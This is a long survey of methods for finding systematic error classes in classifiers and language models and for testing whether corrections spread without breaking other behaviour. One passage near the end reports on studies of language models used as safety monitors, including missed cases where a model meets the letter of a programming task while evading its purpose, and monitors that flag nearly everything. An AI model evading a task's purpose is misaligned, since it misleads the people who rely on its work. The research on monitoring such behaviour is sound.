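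As a correction, they searched the kind of data used for the model's original training for texts containing the phrases, trained the model on those texts, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. This beat training on the same amount of unrelated text in 10 of 11 comparisons, but the gains were modest. In one of the main tests, accuracy was 38.2% with the chosen texts, 36.2% with unrelated texts and 37.4% with no extra texts, and results varied by about one percentage point between runs.

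The texts also seem to have taught a missing operation much better than they taught how to recover from a mistake. Before the correction, a stronger model failed all 56 times it wrote "the inverse of A". Afterward, about half of its attempts with that phrase succeeded. The small model wrote "let's recheck" almost four times as often as before, but its success rate in those attempts rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%.

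### Descriptions in words

A description in ordinary language can cover inputs that share neither a region nor a word. SEAL, an interactive tool that Rajani and colleagues published in 2022, displays examples with high error and describes them in this way. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, go further and use the descriptions to correct the classifier. Their method has four stages:

1. Group the held-out texts, here called the validation set, by meaning, and keep the groups in which the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate.
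2. Show examples from one group to a language model, the explainer, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second language model, the evaluator, which judges whether it fits each of a set of texts from inside and outside the group. The description passes if it fits more than 80% of the texts inside and fewer than 20% of those outside. Otherwise the explainer sees which texts it fitted and which it did not, and tries again, up to five times.
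4. Use the descriptions that passed to write new training examples, or to pick out unlabelled texts for people to label.

The third stage is there because first descriptions tend to be too broad. A description such as "news about technology" might fit every text in a group but also thousands of others that the classifier handles well.

Menon and Srivastava used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the explainer and Mixtral as the evaluator, so that one model would not be evaluating its own output. They tested the method on a small classifier and three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting news articles by subject (AG News) and judging the sentiment of tweets about Covid. The table shows accuracy after adding 1,000 synthetic examples.

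| Training data | TREC | AG News | Covid tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 58.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Plus examples modelled on texts from the group | 78.0% | 80.7% | 48.1% |
| Plus examples written from the first description | 79.0% | 81.0% | 48.6% |
| Plus examples written from the refined description | 79.2% | 83.4% | 49.1% |

Most of the improvement on TREC and AG News came from adding any examples, whether or not they were targeted. Refined descriptions did best on each task, but only the lead on AG News was statistically significant. The table doesn't include a classifier trained on 1,000 ordinary synthetic examples, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from aiming at weak groups. Menon and Srivastava measured accuracy on the same validation set the groups came from, so the gains might be smaller on a new test set.

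Refinement sometimes changed a description only slightly. One first description was "Sci/Tech news articles discuss legal and regulatory challenges in internet and technology sectors", and the refined version described legal and regulatory issues that "are debated in various news articles". Menon and Srivastava consider the mention of debate an important nuance, but a person deciding what to test would probably treat the two descriptions alike. Refinement may also help less when the explainer is better. With the stronger GPT-4 Turbo as the explainer, it raised accuracy on AG News only from 86.4% to 86.9% and lowered it on TREC from 81.1% to 79.6%.

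In the experiment with human labels, choosing the texts about which the classifier was least confident mostly worked better than choosing texts that matched a description, especially when people labelled only a few. Choosing by confidence needs no groups and no language model, but it doesn't show the maintainer what was wrong.

A description does seem to help people recognize a weak group. In a study with 24 participants, those who read a description were right 79% of the time about whether a new text belonged to a weak group, compared with 63% for those who saw only example texts.

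### Ten errors, from group to fresh test

An invented batch of ten errors shows how these steps fit together. They come from a hypothetical sentiment classifier that is 95% accurate overall.

| | Text | Right label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I am a wheelchair user. | neutral | negative |
| 2 | I am a refugee from Syria. | neutral | negative |
| 3 | I am deaf in one ear. | neutral | negative |
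| 4 | I am a widow with two sons. | neutral | negative |
| 5 | My brother is blind. | neutral | negative |
| 6 | The soup wasn't bad at all. | positive | negative |
| 7 | I can't complain about the room. | positive | negative |
| 8 | Nothing about the flight disappointed us. | positive | negative |
| 9 | Great, another two-hour delay. | negative | positive |
| 10 | It arrived on Tuesday. | neutral | positive |

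Texts 1 to 5 have similar content, the same correct label and the same wrong label, so a method like Domino's would probably group them together. Texts 6 to 8 are on different topics, but all give praise by negating a complaint. A method that grouped only by topic might scatter them among other texts about food, hotels and flights. The last two texts don't belong with any of the others.

In the description step, a language model first generates "The writer describes themselves" for texts 1 to 5. This fits four of the five (80%), because text 5 is about a brother. It also fits nine of 20 other validation texts (45%), including several that the classifier labelled correctly. It fails DISCERN's check because the first percentage is too low and the second is too high. The next description, "A plain statement that somebody belongs to a group that often faces hardship," fits all five texts and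 only one of the 20 others, so it passes.

The description now fits the old errors, but the maintainer doesn't yet know whether the classifier also fails on other sentences that fit the description. So the maintainer writes 20 new sentences that fit it and 20 similar ones that don't, such as "I am a plumber" and "My brother is left-handed". The classifier gets 12 of the sentences that fit wrong, and one of the others. An error rate of 60%, compared with 5% for both the similar sentences and the classifier overall, strongly suggests an error class.

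The 12 errors are unevenly spread, however. The classifier gets nine of the ten new sentences about illness or disability wrong, but only three of the ten about migration, race or bereavement. "A plain statement about somebody's illness or disability" would be a better description. But the maintainer arrived at it by looking at these results, so they can't also be used to test it. On another 20 sentences about illness and disability, the classifier gets 17 wrong.

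If the maintainer had stopped when the description passed its check, half of any new training examples might have covered topics the classifier mostly handled well. The refugee and widow errors in the original batch may belong to a smaller class or be isolated. The maintainer could patch the errors on texts 9 and 10 or list them until similar errors turn up.

### Fewer questions for people

Sorting thousands of errors by hand is slow. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) propose asking a person about only the most informative ones. In their example, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London, possibly because it associates cold cities with the north. A program could look for a likely second case of this error, such as a question about whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would be going north or south. GPT-5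 got that wrong too. A person then confirms that the two errors are alike, and the search continues from both.

In their experiment, a small program learned to recognise the members of a slice from the representations of the language model Llama 3.1. The data were online comments that people had already sorted into slices, for instance by whether they mentioned women or Christians. In each round, the program received labels for the comments it was least sure about. For a slice called "disagree", its best result was 85.8% accuracy with 250 of the 12,504 possible labels (2%). That setup needed careful tuning, and simpler ones reached 81% to 83% with 1,000 to 3,500 labels.

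Slices based on identity needed only a few hundred labels, probably because their members share obvious words. When the program was simpler, some slices based on readers' reactions barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. People had defined all the slices beforehand, so the experiment shows that a program can find more members of a known slice with relatively few labels. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it would discover a slice nobody had defined, which is harder.

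### Searching for new errors

All the methods so far depend on errors already in some data set. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new questions for a language model and uses the results to decide what to ask next. Its broad search, called Macro, shows a generating model samples of the topics already covered and prompts it for something different. Its narrow search, called Micro, takes one question and varies its details, such as the names in it, to see whether an error recurs.

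The system keeps the questions in a tree, where each new question branches off an older one. To choose which branch v of a question u to follow, it calculates

p̂(v) + β√(log N(u) / N(v)).

Here p̂(v) is the share of follow-up questions from v that the model got wrong, N is the number of visits to each question, and β controls how much the system favours branches it has hardly tried. Suppose u has had 12 visits, 10 to branch A and 2 to branch B, and the model got 6 follow-ups wrong in A and 1 in B. If β is 1, the scores are 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 for A and 0.50 + 1.11 = 1.61 for B, so the system tries B. If β is 0.1, A scores higher, 0.65 to 0.61.

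After the search, the system groups the failures. It represents each one by the question and a description of what went wrong, so that two failures aren't grouped together only because both questions are about chemistry. It then shows a language model a few typical failures from a group and some from its edge, each paired with the most similar question the tested model got right. These pairs help show where the class stops, much as "I am a plumber" did in the invented batch.

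Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, starting from questions in five existing test sets. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the errors from the existing tests formed two groups and those from the search formed 11. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the numbers were four and ten. The new groups were also smaller and more specific. But in the five models for which they report this figure, the grouping step set aside 32% to 51% of the failures as noise because they didn't fit any group. Many errors apparently remain isolated even after a search designed to find similar ones.

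Fine-tuning two models on the failures also improved their performance on separate sets of error-prone questions. The gains grew until the training set reached about 150 to 200 examples, then shrank slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that larger sets had too many near-repeats. Performance on ordinary test questions stayed stable.

The system uses only questions whose answers it can check, for example by running a program or searching the web. This avoids counting a faulty question as a model error, which caused many false alarms in the automated tests of written expectations. The restriction also excludes most questions of judgement, such as whether "I am a racial minority" should be neutral, which no calculation can establish.

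### A catalogue of mistakes

Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, sort errors by what went wrong in the answer instead of by the kind of input that caused them. In their ErrorMap method, a language model reads a wrong answer, compares it with correct answers from other models where available, and gives the first major mistake a short label. Further steps merge thousands of these labels into categories and can subdivide the categories.

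ErrorAtlas is a catalogue of errors made by 83 models across 35 data sets. Its 17 categories come from a sample of about 7,000 failures. Logical reasoning errors were the most common, followed by answers that left out something required. The categories can correct a misleading impression, given by a test's name, of why models fail it. On three demanding tests, two of reasoning and one of both reasoning and knowledge, about 44% of errors had little to do with reasoning, such as miscalculations, miscounts or missing parts.

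Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the catalogue covered 95.2% of the failures. They also had another language model choose between each error's assigned category and a random alternative, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy, since guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often plainly wrong.

A category such as "computation error" is also not yet an error class, because it doesn't identify which inputs lead to the mistake. A maintainer would need to subdivide it into something testable, such as sums that involve converting percentages. The method needs an answer with some content to analyse, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out many classification tasks. A label such as "negative" alone doesn't show where the classifier went wrong.

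### Separating the mechanism from the case

Errors with the same cause can look unrelated. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (Yuan and Qian, 2026) gives an example from AppWorld, a test in which an AI agent carries out tasks in simulated apps. The agent had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it read only the first page of results. Later, it had to accept all pending payment requests from roommates and coworkers on Venmo. It accepted two out of ten, again after reading an incomplete list.

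Yuan and Qian's system, Forge, keeps a memory of failure mechanisms. After each failure, a language model reads the task, the record of what the agent did and the feedback. It then assigns the failure to a known mechanism, revises that mechanism's description or adds a new mechanism. Forge put the Spotify and Venmo failures under "incomplete paginated search", meaning that the agent took the first page for the full list. Grouping by topic would have put one with music and the other with money. The mechanism's description names neither app, but the memory keeps the two original cases as evidence.

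Forge uses each mechanism to write new training tasks, which it varies in four ways. Yuan and Qian illustrate the four ways with a question about the actor who played Marty McFly. The program answered "Michael J. Fox", but the answer key had "Michael Andrew Fox", so Forge recorded the mechanism as giving the wrong form of a name.

- A positive variant keeps the requirement but changes the case. It asks for the full name of an actor in *Men in Black*, who is Willard Carroll Smith II.
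- A negative variant needs the opposite behaviour. It asks for the professional name of the actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson, so "Whoopi Goldberg" is right.
- A boundary variant changes one condition. It asks for the name by which Fox is known professionally, which makes "Michael J. Fox" correct.
- A stress variant adds distractions. It asks for the full name of the musician Prince and includes articles about other people called Prince.

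The negative and boundary variants guard against a new shortcut, such as always giving the longest name.

Forge uses the failures and the new tasks to revise a language model's instructions, not its parameters. Across eight tests, the average score was 55.7% with the original instructions and 64.2% after revising them on the existing tasks. Adding new tasks based on randomly chosen examples lowered the score to 62.4%. Basing the new tasks on the failure memory raised it to 68.2%, and the four kinds of variation raised it further to 72.2%. In this comparison, knowing what had gone wrong mattered far more than having extra examples. In all 12 comparisons Yuan and Qian ran, the new tasks also helped the other methods tested, three that revise instructions and one that trains the model itself.

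The Marty McFly case also shows that mining errors can spread a labelling mistake, which a patch would confine to one case. Most people would accept "Michael J. Fox", and the question did not ask for a birth name. The program's mistake was arguably a quirk of the answer key, but Forge turned it into a general rule with new training tasks.

### Errors that are not in the data

d'Eon and colleagues warn that their method can show that a systematic error exists but not that a model has none. The Spotlight found the Spanish reviews because Amazon's customers had written some. The classifier had learned from English sentences alone, and a search of held-out texts from the same source would have found no problem with Spanish.

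A class can also be in the data but too small to find. In the earlier hypothetical set of 500 texts, about ten were self-descriptions, and the classifier got seven of those wrong. When d'Eon and colleagues searched text, they set the minimum spotlight size to 5% of the data, or 25 texts in this example. Even a spotlight centred on the self-descriptions would have to include at least 15 other texts. A smaller minimum might isolate the self-descriptions, but d'Eon and colleagues found that very small spotlights had no visible theme.

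Systems that write their own inputs, such as ProbeLLM and Forge, can test cases outside an existing data set. They are still limited to inputs that a language model can generate and answers that can be checked. The errors they group together may also lack a common cause, even when the group's description is convincing, and establishing one takes further experiments.

Like Pioneer Agent, all these methods miss a class of errors if whoever labelled the data made the same mistake as the model. So even a search that starts from the model's errors depends on somebody's judgement about how the model should behave.

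## Whether a correction reaches its class without breaking others

A maintainer who has corrected "I am a racial minority" will probably try the new model on a few similar sentences. How much this tells them depends on how similar those sentences are to the corrected one. "I belong to a racial minority" is very close, "I am a cancer survivor" is less close, and "My brother is blind" is less close still. Malon and colleagues reported 99% accuracy on unseen sentences after training on ten, but the unseen sentences came from the same templates as the ten. Other researchers have tested on examples that are less similar to their training examples, and their results vary much more.

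### Longer sentences, bigger numbers

In the 2019 inoculation experiments, training on a hundred examples sometimes removed a weakness. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, asked whether a model corrected this way has learned the missing skill or only the style of the examples. They studied two weaknesses of a BERT model for natural language inference.

One of the model's weaknesses was verbs with two objects. "The allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land" implies "The allies have promised to lend some of their land to Italy", but not "The allies have promised to lend Italy". The model treated nearly all such pairs as implications, so it was right on 99.9% of the true implications and 2.3% of the non-implications. After training on 4,000 examples, it was right on about 90% of the non-implications too.

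The researchers then trained the model only on simple sentences, with fewer than 16 words, and tested it on complex ones, with more than 25. It did worse on these than a model trained on complex sentences, which did well on both kinds. Replacing "lend" with a verb the model had not seen in the examples made little difference, so a maintainer who varied only the vocabulary would have missed the effect of sentence complexity.

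The opposite was true for the other weakness, comparing numbers. The model had to recognise that "There are 3 apples on the table" implies "There are more than 2 apples on the table". Sentence complexity hardly mattered, with a gap of at most 3.2 points after 3,000 examples, but the range of the numbers mattered a great deal. A model trained on numbers from 30 to 49 did well on new sentences with numbers in that range. On numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, it stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples, and more examples had stopped helping.

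A model that had learned what "more than" means would do as well with 72 as with 42. Rozen and colleagues suggest that theirs had mostly memorised pairs of numbers. They could easily have missed this, because the model became almost perfect after 100,000 examples when the training and test sentences both used numbers from 2 to 999. Training on numbers also reduced its accuracy on ordinary inference data by up to 6.5%, compared with about 2% for the verbs.

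BERT dates from 2018, and a current language model would do well on both tasks. The warning about test sets is still more useful than the scores. A maintainer can learn whether a correction has spread only by testing it on examples that differ from the training examples in some way that should not matter, and it is hard to know beforehand which difference to test.

### Leaving out a whole functionality

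Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, made this kind of check systematic. They used CheckList's published tests for sentiment analysis, spotting duplicate questions, and answering questions about a paragraph. The tests' functionalities belong to broader classes, such as negation.

They trained BERT models on some of the tests together with ordinary data, and measured how far the benefit reached in several ways:

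- **New test cases.** The model trains on examples of every functionality and faces different examples of the same ones.
- **A new functionality.** The researchers remove one functionality from training and test the model on it. They repeat this until each functionality has had its turn.
- **A new functionality class.** They do the same with a whole class, so a model tested on negation has seen no negation tests at all.

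A model could pass the tests and become useless for its job, so Luz de Araujo and Roth combined two figures into one score. If s is the average pass rate on the behavioural tests and a is accuracy on ordinary held-out data, the score is their harmonic mean:

G = 2sa / (s + a)

G, the harmonic mean of the pass rate and ordinary accuracy, is low when either figure is low. A model with a pass rate of 90% and an ordinary accuracy of 4% has a plain average of 47 but a G of only 7.7.

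| Combined score | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary data and tests, new test cases | 94.2 | 94.0 | 91.4 |
| The same, new functionality | 91.0 | 77.9 | 66.5 |
| The same, new functionality class | 80.1 | 72.6 | 64.4 |

In reading comprehension, training did not help with functionalities that were left out of it. Solving the formula for s gives the pass rates. The model passed about 56% of the reading tests before it trained on any. Afterwards it passed about 98% of new cases of the trained functionalities and about 54% of cases of the functionalities left out. Someone who checked only new cases of the trained functionalities would miss this and conclude that training had been a great success on all three tasks.

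Results were much better for sentiment analysis, where the pass rate rose from about 61% to 91% on unseen functionalities and to 71% on unseen classes. Some of this gain may simply reflect differences between the ordinary training data and the tests. The training data consisted of film reviews labelled positive or negative, while the tests included tweets about airlines and sentences that should be labelled neutral. Training on any of the tests would have taught the model something about tweets and neutral sentences, which would help it pass the other tests.

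The researchers also tried training a finished model further on the tests alone, which takes less computation. In reading comprehension, the share of ordinary questions the model answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, yet it still passed about 90% of the behavioural tests. Some models trained this way answered certain questions with the first word of the paragraph, a full stop or nothing at all. A model that always answers with a full stop passes every invariance test. The models with this habit still gave sensible answers to the tests that required a particular answer, so the damage did not show in the test results.

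Luz de Araujo and Roth do not recommend training on behavioural tests with the methods they studied. Their results suggest that training on a suite of tests does not necessarily make a model generally reliable. Some corrections did spread, however, since the sentiment model improved on whole classes it had not been trained on.

### Repairs in several rounds

Corrections based on templates may spread so unevenly because template sentences are very similar. Ribeiro and Lundberg compared them with sentences that people collect using AdaTest.

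The researchers started with two classifiers built on RoBERTa-Large. The duplicate-question classifier got more than 20% of cases wrong in 22 of CheckList's 53 topics, and the sentiment classifier did so in 11 of 39. For each classifier, the researchers chose six topics with high failure rates and tried to repair them in two ways. One used 50 sentences from CheckList's templates. The other started with five sentences and repeated AdaTest's cycle of searching and retraining until failures became hard to find. This took about three rounds for duplicate questions and four for sentiment, and produced about 42 and 56 examples per topic, respectively. In both cases, half of the training material was replayed old data.

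The template sentences often fixed the intended topic but broke others. The sentences from repeated testing fixed their topics and some related ones, and in the vast majority of cases broke nothing. The researchers also tested the classifiers on data unrelated to CheckList.

| Accuracy after repairing six topics | Before | Template sentences | Repeated testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary data | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
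| Duplicate questions, PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary data | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, DynaSent | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

PAWS is a difficult set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The template sentences made the classifier considerably worse on it, probably because it learned new shortcuts from them. Using up to 500 template sentences per topic instead of 50 gave similar results. Thousands of labelled examples from another program, which makes small edits to existing questions, also lowered accuracy on PAWS, to 37.8%. Repeated testing raised accuracy to 53.8%, which is impressive beside these losses but still poor, since random guessing would score about 50%.

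Repeating the rounds of searching and training seems to have mattered more than the language model. Training on sentences from the first round alone also broke other topics, even though those sentences were more varied than the template sentences. In one topic, the classifier had to learn that "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?" are the same question. After the first correction, it also treated "more X" and "more of the opposite of X" as duplicates, along with unrelated pairs such as "more British" and "less American". CheckList had no test for either mistake. The next round of searching found both, and the next round of training corrected them.

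### What the repaired topics still got wrong

Khani and Ribeiro then went back to the six repaired topics for duplicate questions. Ribeiro had worked on both projects, so this was no attack by a rival. Their method, CoDev, also uses a language model to propose sentences, but it has a different way of deciding which ones deserve a person's attention:

1. A small model learns the topic alone, from whatever examples exist. It knows nothing else, so it has no older habits to get in the way.
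2. The language model generates more sentences on the topic, steering towards those on which the small model and the main classifier disagree.
3. A person labels these sentences. Each label shows that one of the two models is wrong, and both models then train on it.
4. The process repeats until the two models stop disagreeing.

Khani and Ribeiro gave CoDev the examples from the earlier repair. It quickly found about five more kinds of bug in every topic, each with many failures. In the topic about opposites, the repaired classifier labeled becoming "a mysterious person" and becoming "someone with no mystery" as the same, but labeled becoming "a blind person" and becoming "someone who has lost his (physical) vision" as different. Users had stopped the earlier search when they could no longer easily find failures, which was a poor sign that none were left.

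They also measured how much one repair damages another. They trained one classifier on an original topic and a second on that topic plus a new one. They then generated sentences on the original topic, picked 50 on which the two classifiers disagreed, and labelled them by hand to see whether adding the new topic had introduced an error or corrected one.

| New topic | Method | Broken | Fixed | Neither |
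|---|---|---|---|---|
| An added modifier changes the question | AdaTest | 24 | 2 | 24 |
| | CoDev | 7 | 5 | 38 |
| "Less X" means "more of its opposite" | AdaTest | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| | CoDev | 9 | 20 | 21 |

Every sentence in the sample was one on which the two classifiers disagreed, and Khani and Ribeiro do not say how common such sentences were, so these figures are not failure rates. The last column counts sentences that were invalid, off the topic or impossible to label clearly. Excluding those, AdaTest's new topic did harm in 24 of 26 cases in the first comparison, and CoDev's in 7 of 12. The difference is real, but smaller than the raw counts of 24 and 7 make it look. CoDev also started with AdaTest's examples and added more, so the extra data may account for part of its lead.

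A more controlled experiment reused the reviews that always praised batteries and always criticised skin products. Adding more of these had lowered accuracy on the full range of battery and skin-product reviews to 80.7%. CoDev started with ten biased reviews and added as many reviews as the plain method had, but its classifier reached 94.5% on the full range. The language model began writing complaints about batteries and praise for skin creams because the two models disagreed on those reviews. Another classifier supplied the labels, so the experiment shows that the search can escape a bias but doesn't show whether people would label its proposals equally well.

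When Khani and Ribeiro used disagreement to choose from existing texts instead of generating new ones, the advantage nearly vanished. Average accuracy on two inference topics was 91.9% when they chose texts by disagreement and 91.6% when they chose the texts the classifier was least sure about. Much of CoDev's benefit therefore probably comes from generating sentences that nobody had collected.

### Thirty repaired topics in a picture classifier

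The best evidence that a repair can fix a whole class of errors without causing others comes from image recognition. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a version of AdaTest for pictures. A user types a description such as "stop sign", the program fetches matching pictures from a collection of five billion, and the user marks those the classifier gets wrong. The program then looks for pictures similar to the failures, and the user narrows the description, for example to stop signs partly covered in snow.

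The researchers trained a large image classifier on 20 pictures from each of 30 failing topics found in this way, each involving bananas, brooms, candles, lemons, sandals or wine bottles. For comparison, they trained another copy on 600 ordinary pictures of the same six things. They tested both on up to 50 new pictures per topic, some from the original collection and some from a Google search.

| Accuracy on | Before | 600 ordinary pictures | 600 pictures from failing topics |
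|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired topics, original collection | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Repaired topics, Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 19 control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, the ordinary test data | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The six things in five other test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

The control topics make this experiment more convincing than most. Before the repair, the classifier often mistook a lemon next to a cup of tea for consommé. The repair could have taught it to label any brown liquid "lemon", so Gao and colleagues checked whether it still recognised consommé. They also checked microwaves in kitchens, because the classifier had labelled pictures of bananas on kitchen counters as microwaves. Overall performance did not drop on any of these nearby topics or on ImageNet.

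Ordinary pictures of the same objects also produced more than half of the improvement on the repaired topics, 9.9 of 18.6 points. Gao and colleagues did not leave any topic out of training to see whether repairing the others would fix it. Their main test resembles the easiest of Luz de Araujo and Roth's tests, which uses new cases of something the model has practised, although the gains on the five other test sets suggest that the benefit went somewhat further. They also note that they used few categories and a very large model, and that smaller models may forget more.

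This is still a good result for people who favour quick corrections. Each topic needed only 20 examples, and the damage that others had found did not appear. But the users had looked for groups of failures with a common description, rather than simply collecting errors, and had refined the description until the classifier failed on it reliably. This amounts to error-class discovery.

### One shortcut hiding behind another

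A correction can remove the shortcut it targets and still cause new errors. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* using UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that each show a car, a background and another object at the side. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training pictures, 95% of city cars have a city background, and 95% appear with a city object such as a fire hydrant. Country cars mostly appear on field roads or in forests, with cows or horses.

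The two shortcuts are independent, so both point to the right answer in 90.25% of the training pictures (0.95 × 0.95), and both point to the wrong one in 0.25%. Li and colleagues measured how far accuracy fell when only the background was misleading, when only the object was, and when both were. They found that methods for making a classifier rely less on one shortcut often made it rely more on the other.

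They also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a widely used image benchmark, that had gone unnoticed, so nobody could have deliberately balanced a correction against it. Many of the training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the contact details of carton factories. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test picture, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it misclassified a goldfish as a carton.

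Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains when the effect occurs, using a simplified linear model. The real content of the picture and each shortcut have a strength. The strengths add up, with a minus sign for any shortcut that points the wrong way, and the classifier is right if the total is above zero:

total = content + helpful shortcuts − misleading shortcuts

Removing a shortcut deletes its term. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 3, the background 2 and the object 4.

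| Background | Object | No correction | Background removed | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps | helps | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| misleads | helps | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| helps | misleads | 1 | −1 | 5 |
| misleads | misleads | −3 | −1 | 1 |

At first, the classifier fails only when both shortcuts point to the wrong label. Removing the background shortcut makes it fail on a new kind of picture, a city car on a city street next to a cow, because the street had been helping to outweigh the cow. This is a hidden side effect of a well-aimed correction, since the classifier had been getting these pictures right for a bad reason.

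The table also shows that removing shortcuts one at a time can help. Removing only the background shortcut raises the worst total from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model removing a shortcut can never make the worst case worse. Removing the object shortcut alone is enough here, because the car then outweighs the background.

Experiments with real networks followed the same pattern. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Removing the background shortcut raised accuracy on the worst group of pictures from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In a test with eight artificial shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs, removing four lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where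 only the other four were misleading, a drop that a maintainer testing only for the removed four would have missed.

Alavi also reran UrbanCars with a method that trains a model, collects its mistakes and trains again with extra weight on them, which is almost purely correction from observed errors. The method closed the gap for misleading backgrounds but widened the gap for misleading objects to 16.4 points. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 20% to 71%, so the correction was well worth making even though it made some errors more common.

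Faulty corrections do much more harm when some shortcuts remain. In the bird pictures, Alavi let through a few edits that swapped the bird but kept the old label. With only the background shortcut removed, 5% of such edits cut accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%.

### Large language models since 2025

Most of these experiments used models built for one task. The evidence is mixed so far on whether large language models generalize more readily from a correction, as one might expect from their much broader abilities.

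*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tests language models used as monitors, which read what another model has done and flag misbehaviour. It provides a clear test because it leaves whole kinds of failure out of the training. Fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-4B on safety and permission violations in programming tasks cut the share of these it missed from 59% to zero, with few false alarms. But after this training it missed 86% of cases where a model satisfies the letter of a programming task and evades its purpose. When the training instead covered flattery and bias in answers to questions, the monitor missed very little in nearly every category, but only because it flagged nearly everything, with false-alarm rates of 64% to 93%.

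On a test that counted only misses, that monitor would have appeared to generalise very well. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a milder form of the same mistake. A model trained to recognise cyberattacks also began to flag chemical hazards and misinformation, although its instructions asked only about cyberattacks. After training on harmful texts, a model could even answer "yes" to such texts when asked whether the user was French, because it had learned to answer the training question regardless of the new one. Adding general instruction-following examples to the training data reduced both problems.

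Other corrections have spread more usefully. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), training on about 900 tasks with expert-written scoring criteria raised Qwen3-4B's score on unseen tasks of the same type from 57.9% to 73.4%. Although every training task was a single request, the model's score on a separate test of retaining instructions over a long conversation also rose, from 23.6% to 45.7%. However, these tasks taught a broad skill, and a maintainer correcting one narrow class of error would rarely have 900 such varied examples.

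Model size may also matter. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) reports fine-tuning models on a mixture of stereotypes to correct their own stereotyped answers. A model with three billion parameters also improved on three kinds of stereotype left out of the training, while one with a billion parameters improved little. Both are tiny by current standards, so the failures of small models may be weak evidence of what the largest can do.

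Some errors are hard to correct whatever examples are used. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) sorts failures in mathematics by whether the model could find the step it needed and whether it could carry that step out. Three training methods repaired 20% to 24% of the failures in which the model could carry out the step but had not found it, and only 7% to 10% of those in which it could do neither. Atreja and colleagues found a similar limit with trivia questions. Their system attributed 89% of a small model's failures to facts the model did not know, and stopped trying to correct those failures through training.

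Failures caused by rewording a problem seem especially hard to fix. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning a few selected layers of Llama-3 fixed 11.3% of them. Adding a fixed correction to a model's internal values while it runs fixed between 5.2% and 12.2%, depending on the model. Directly editing some of Qwen's parameters made it slightly worse, and most of the edited cases produced garbled answers. Researchers could not repair most of these failures even though they knew the error class and had some idea where in the network it arose.

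A narrow correction can at least leave a model's other behavior unchanged. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) compares a language model working as an agent before and after narrow fine-tuning, with three runs each. Of nine kinds of failure, only needless repetition of steps changed by more than the variation between runs, so the correction apparently didn't measurably worsen or improve the other eight. The share of attempts with no failure rose to 23%.

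### What makes a correction spread

Variety helps most when it covers the features a model might wrongly rely on. In Rozen and colleagues' experiment, these were sentence structure for the verbs and the size of the numbers for the comparisons. A maintainer who doesn't know which feature matters can vary many at once. In one of Alavi's experiments with natural language inference, a model trained on all 12 ways of rewriting sentences scored 64.7% on a difficult test, compared with 62.8% for rewritings chosen from the model's mistakes and 59.0% for ordinary training, so searching for the error class had no advantage over using every rewriting. Near-identical examples also seem to add little, as in Huang and colleagues' repairs.

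A good diagnosis can still help. *LegendBench* (2026) reports a small study in which Qwen3-8B learned to read chart legends. Training on randomly chosen examples from a new test collection improved its results on unseen items from that collection but worsened them on an older chart test. Examples aimed at the diagnosed weakness gave larger gains. This may differ from Alavi's result because the 12 kinds of rewriting already covered most of what mattered, while a random sample of chart questions did not.

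Contrasting cases show a model where a rule stops applying. Luz de Araujo and Roth give an example from duplicate-question detection. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" and "Is Sophia dating Natalie?" ask the same thing, but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" and "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" do not. A model trained on only one kind of pair may give every pair with swapped names the same label, and so get the other kind entirely wrong. A model trained on neither kind can do better, so training on half of a contrast can be worse than making no correction.

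Replaying old data also helps. When Luz de Araujo and Roth mixed ordinary questions with the behavioural tests in the second stage of training, the reading model's exact-match accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 3.8% after training on the tests alone. Replay is an easy precaution, but it protects only what the old data contain. Pictures with a helpful background and a misleading object made up less than 5% of UrbanCars, so replaying a random sample would do little to preserve accuracy on them.

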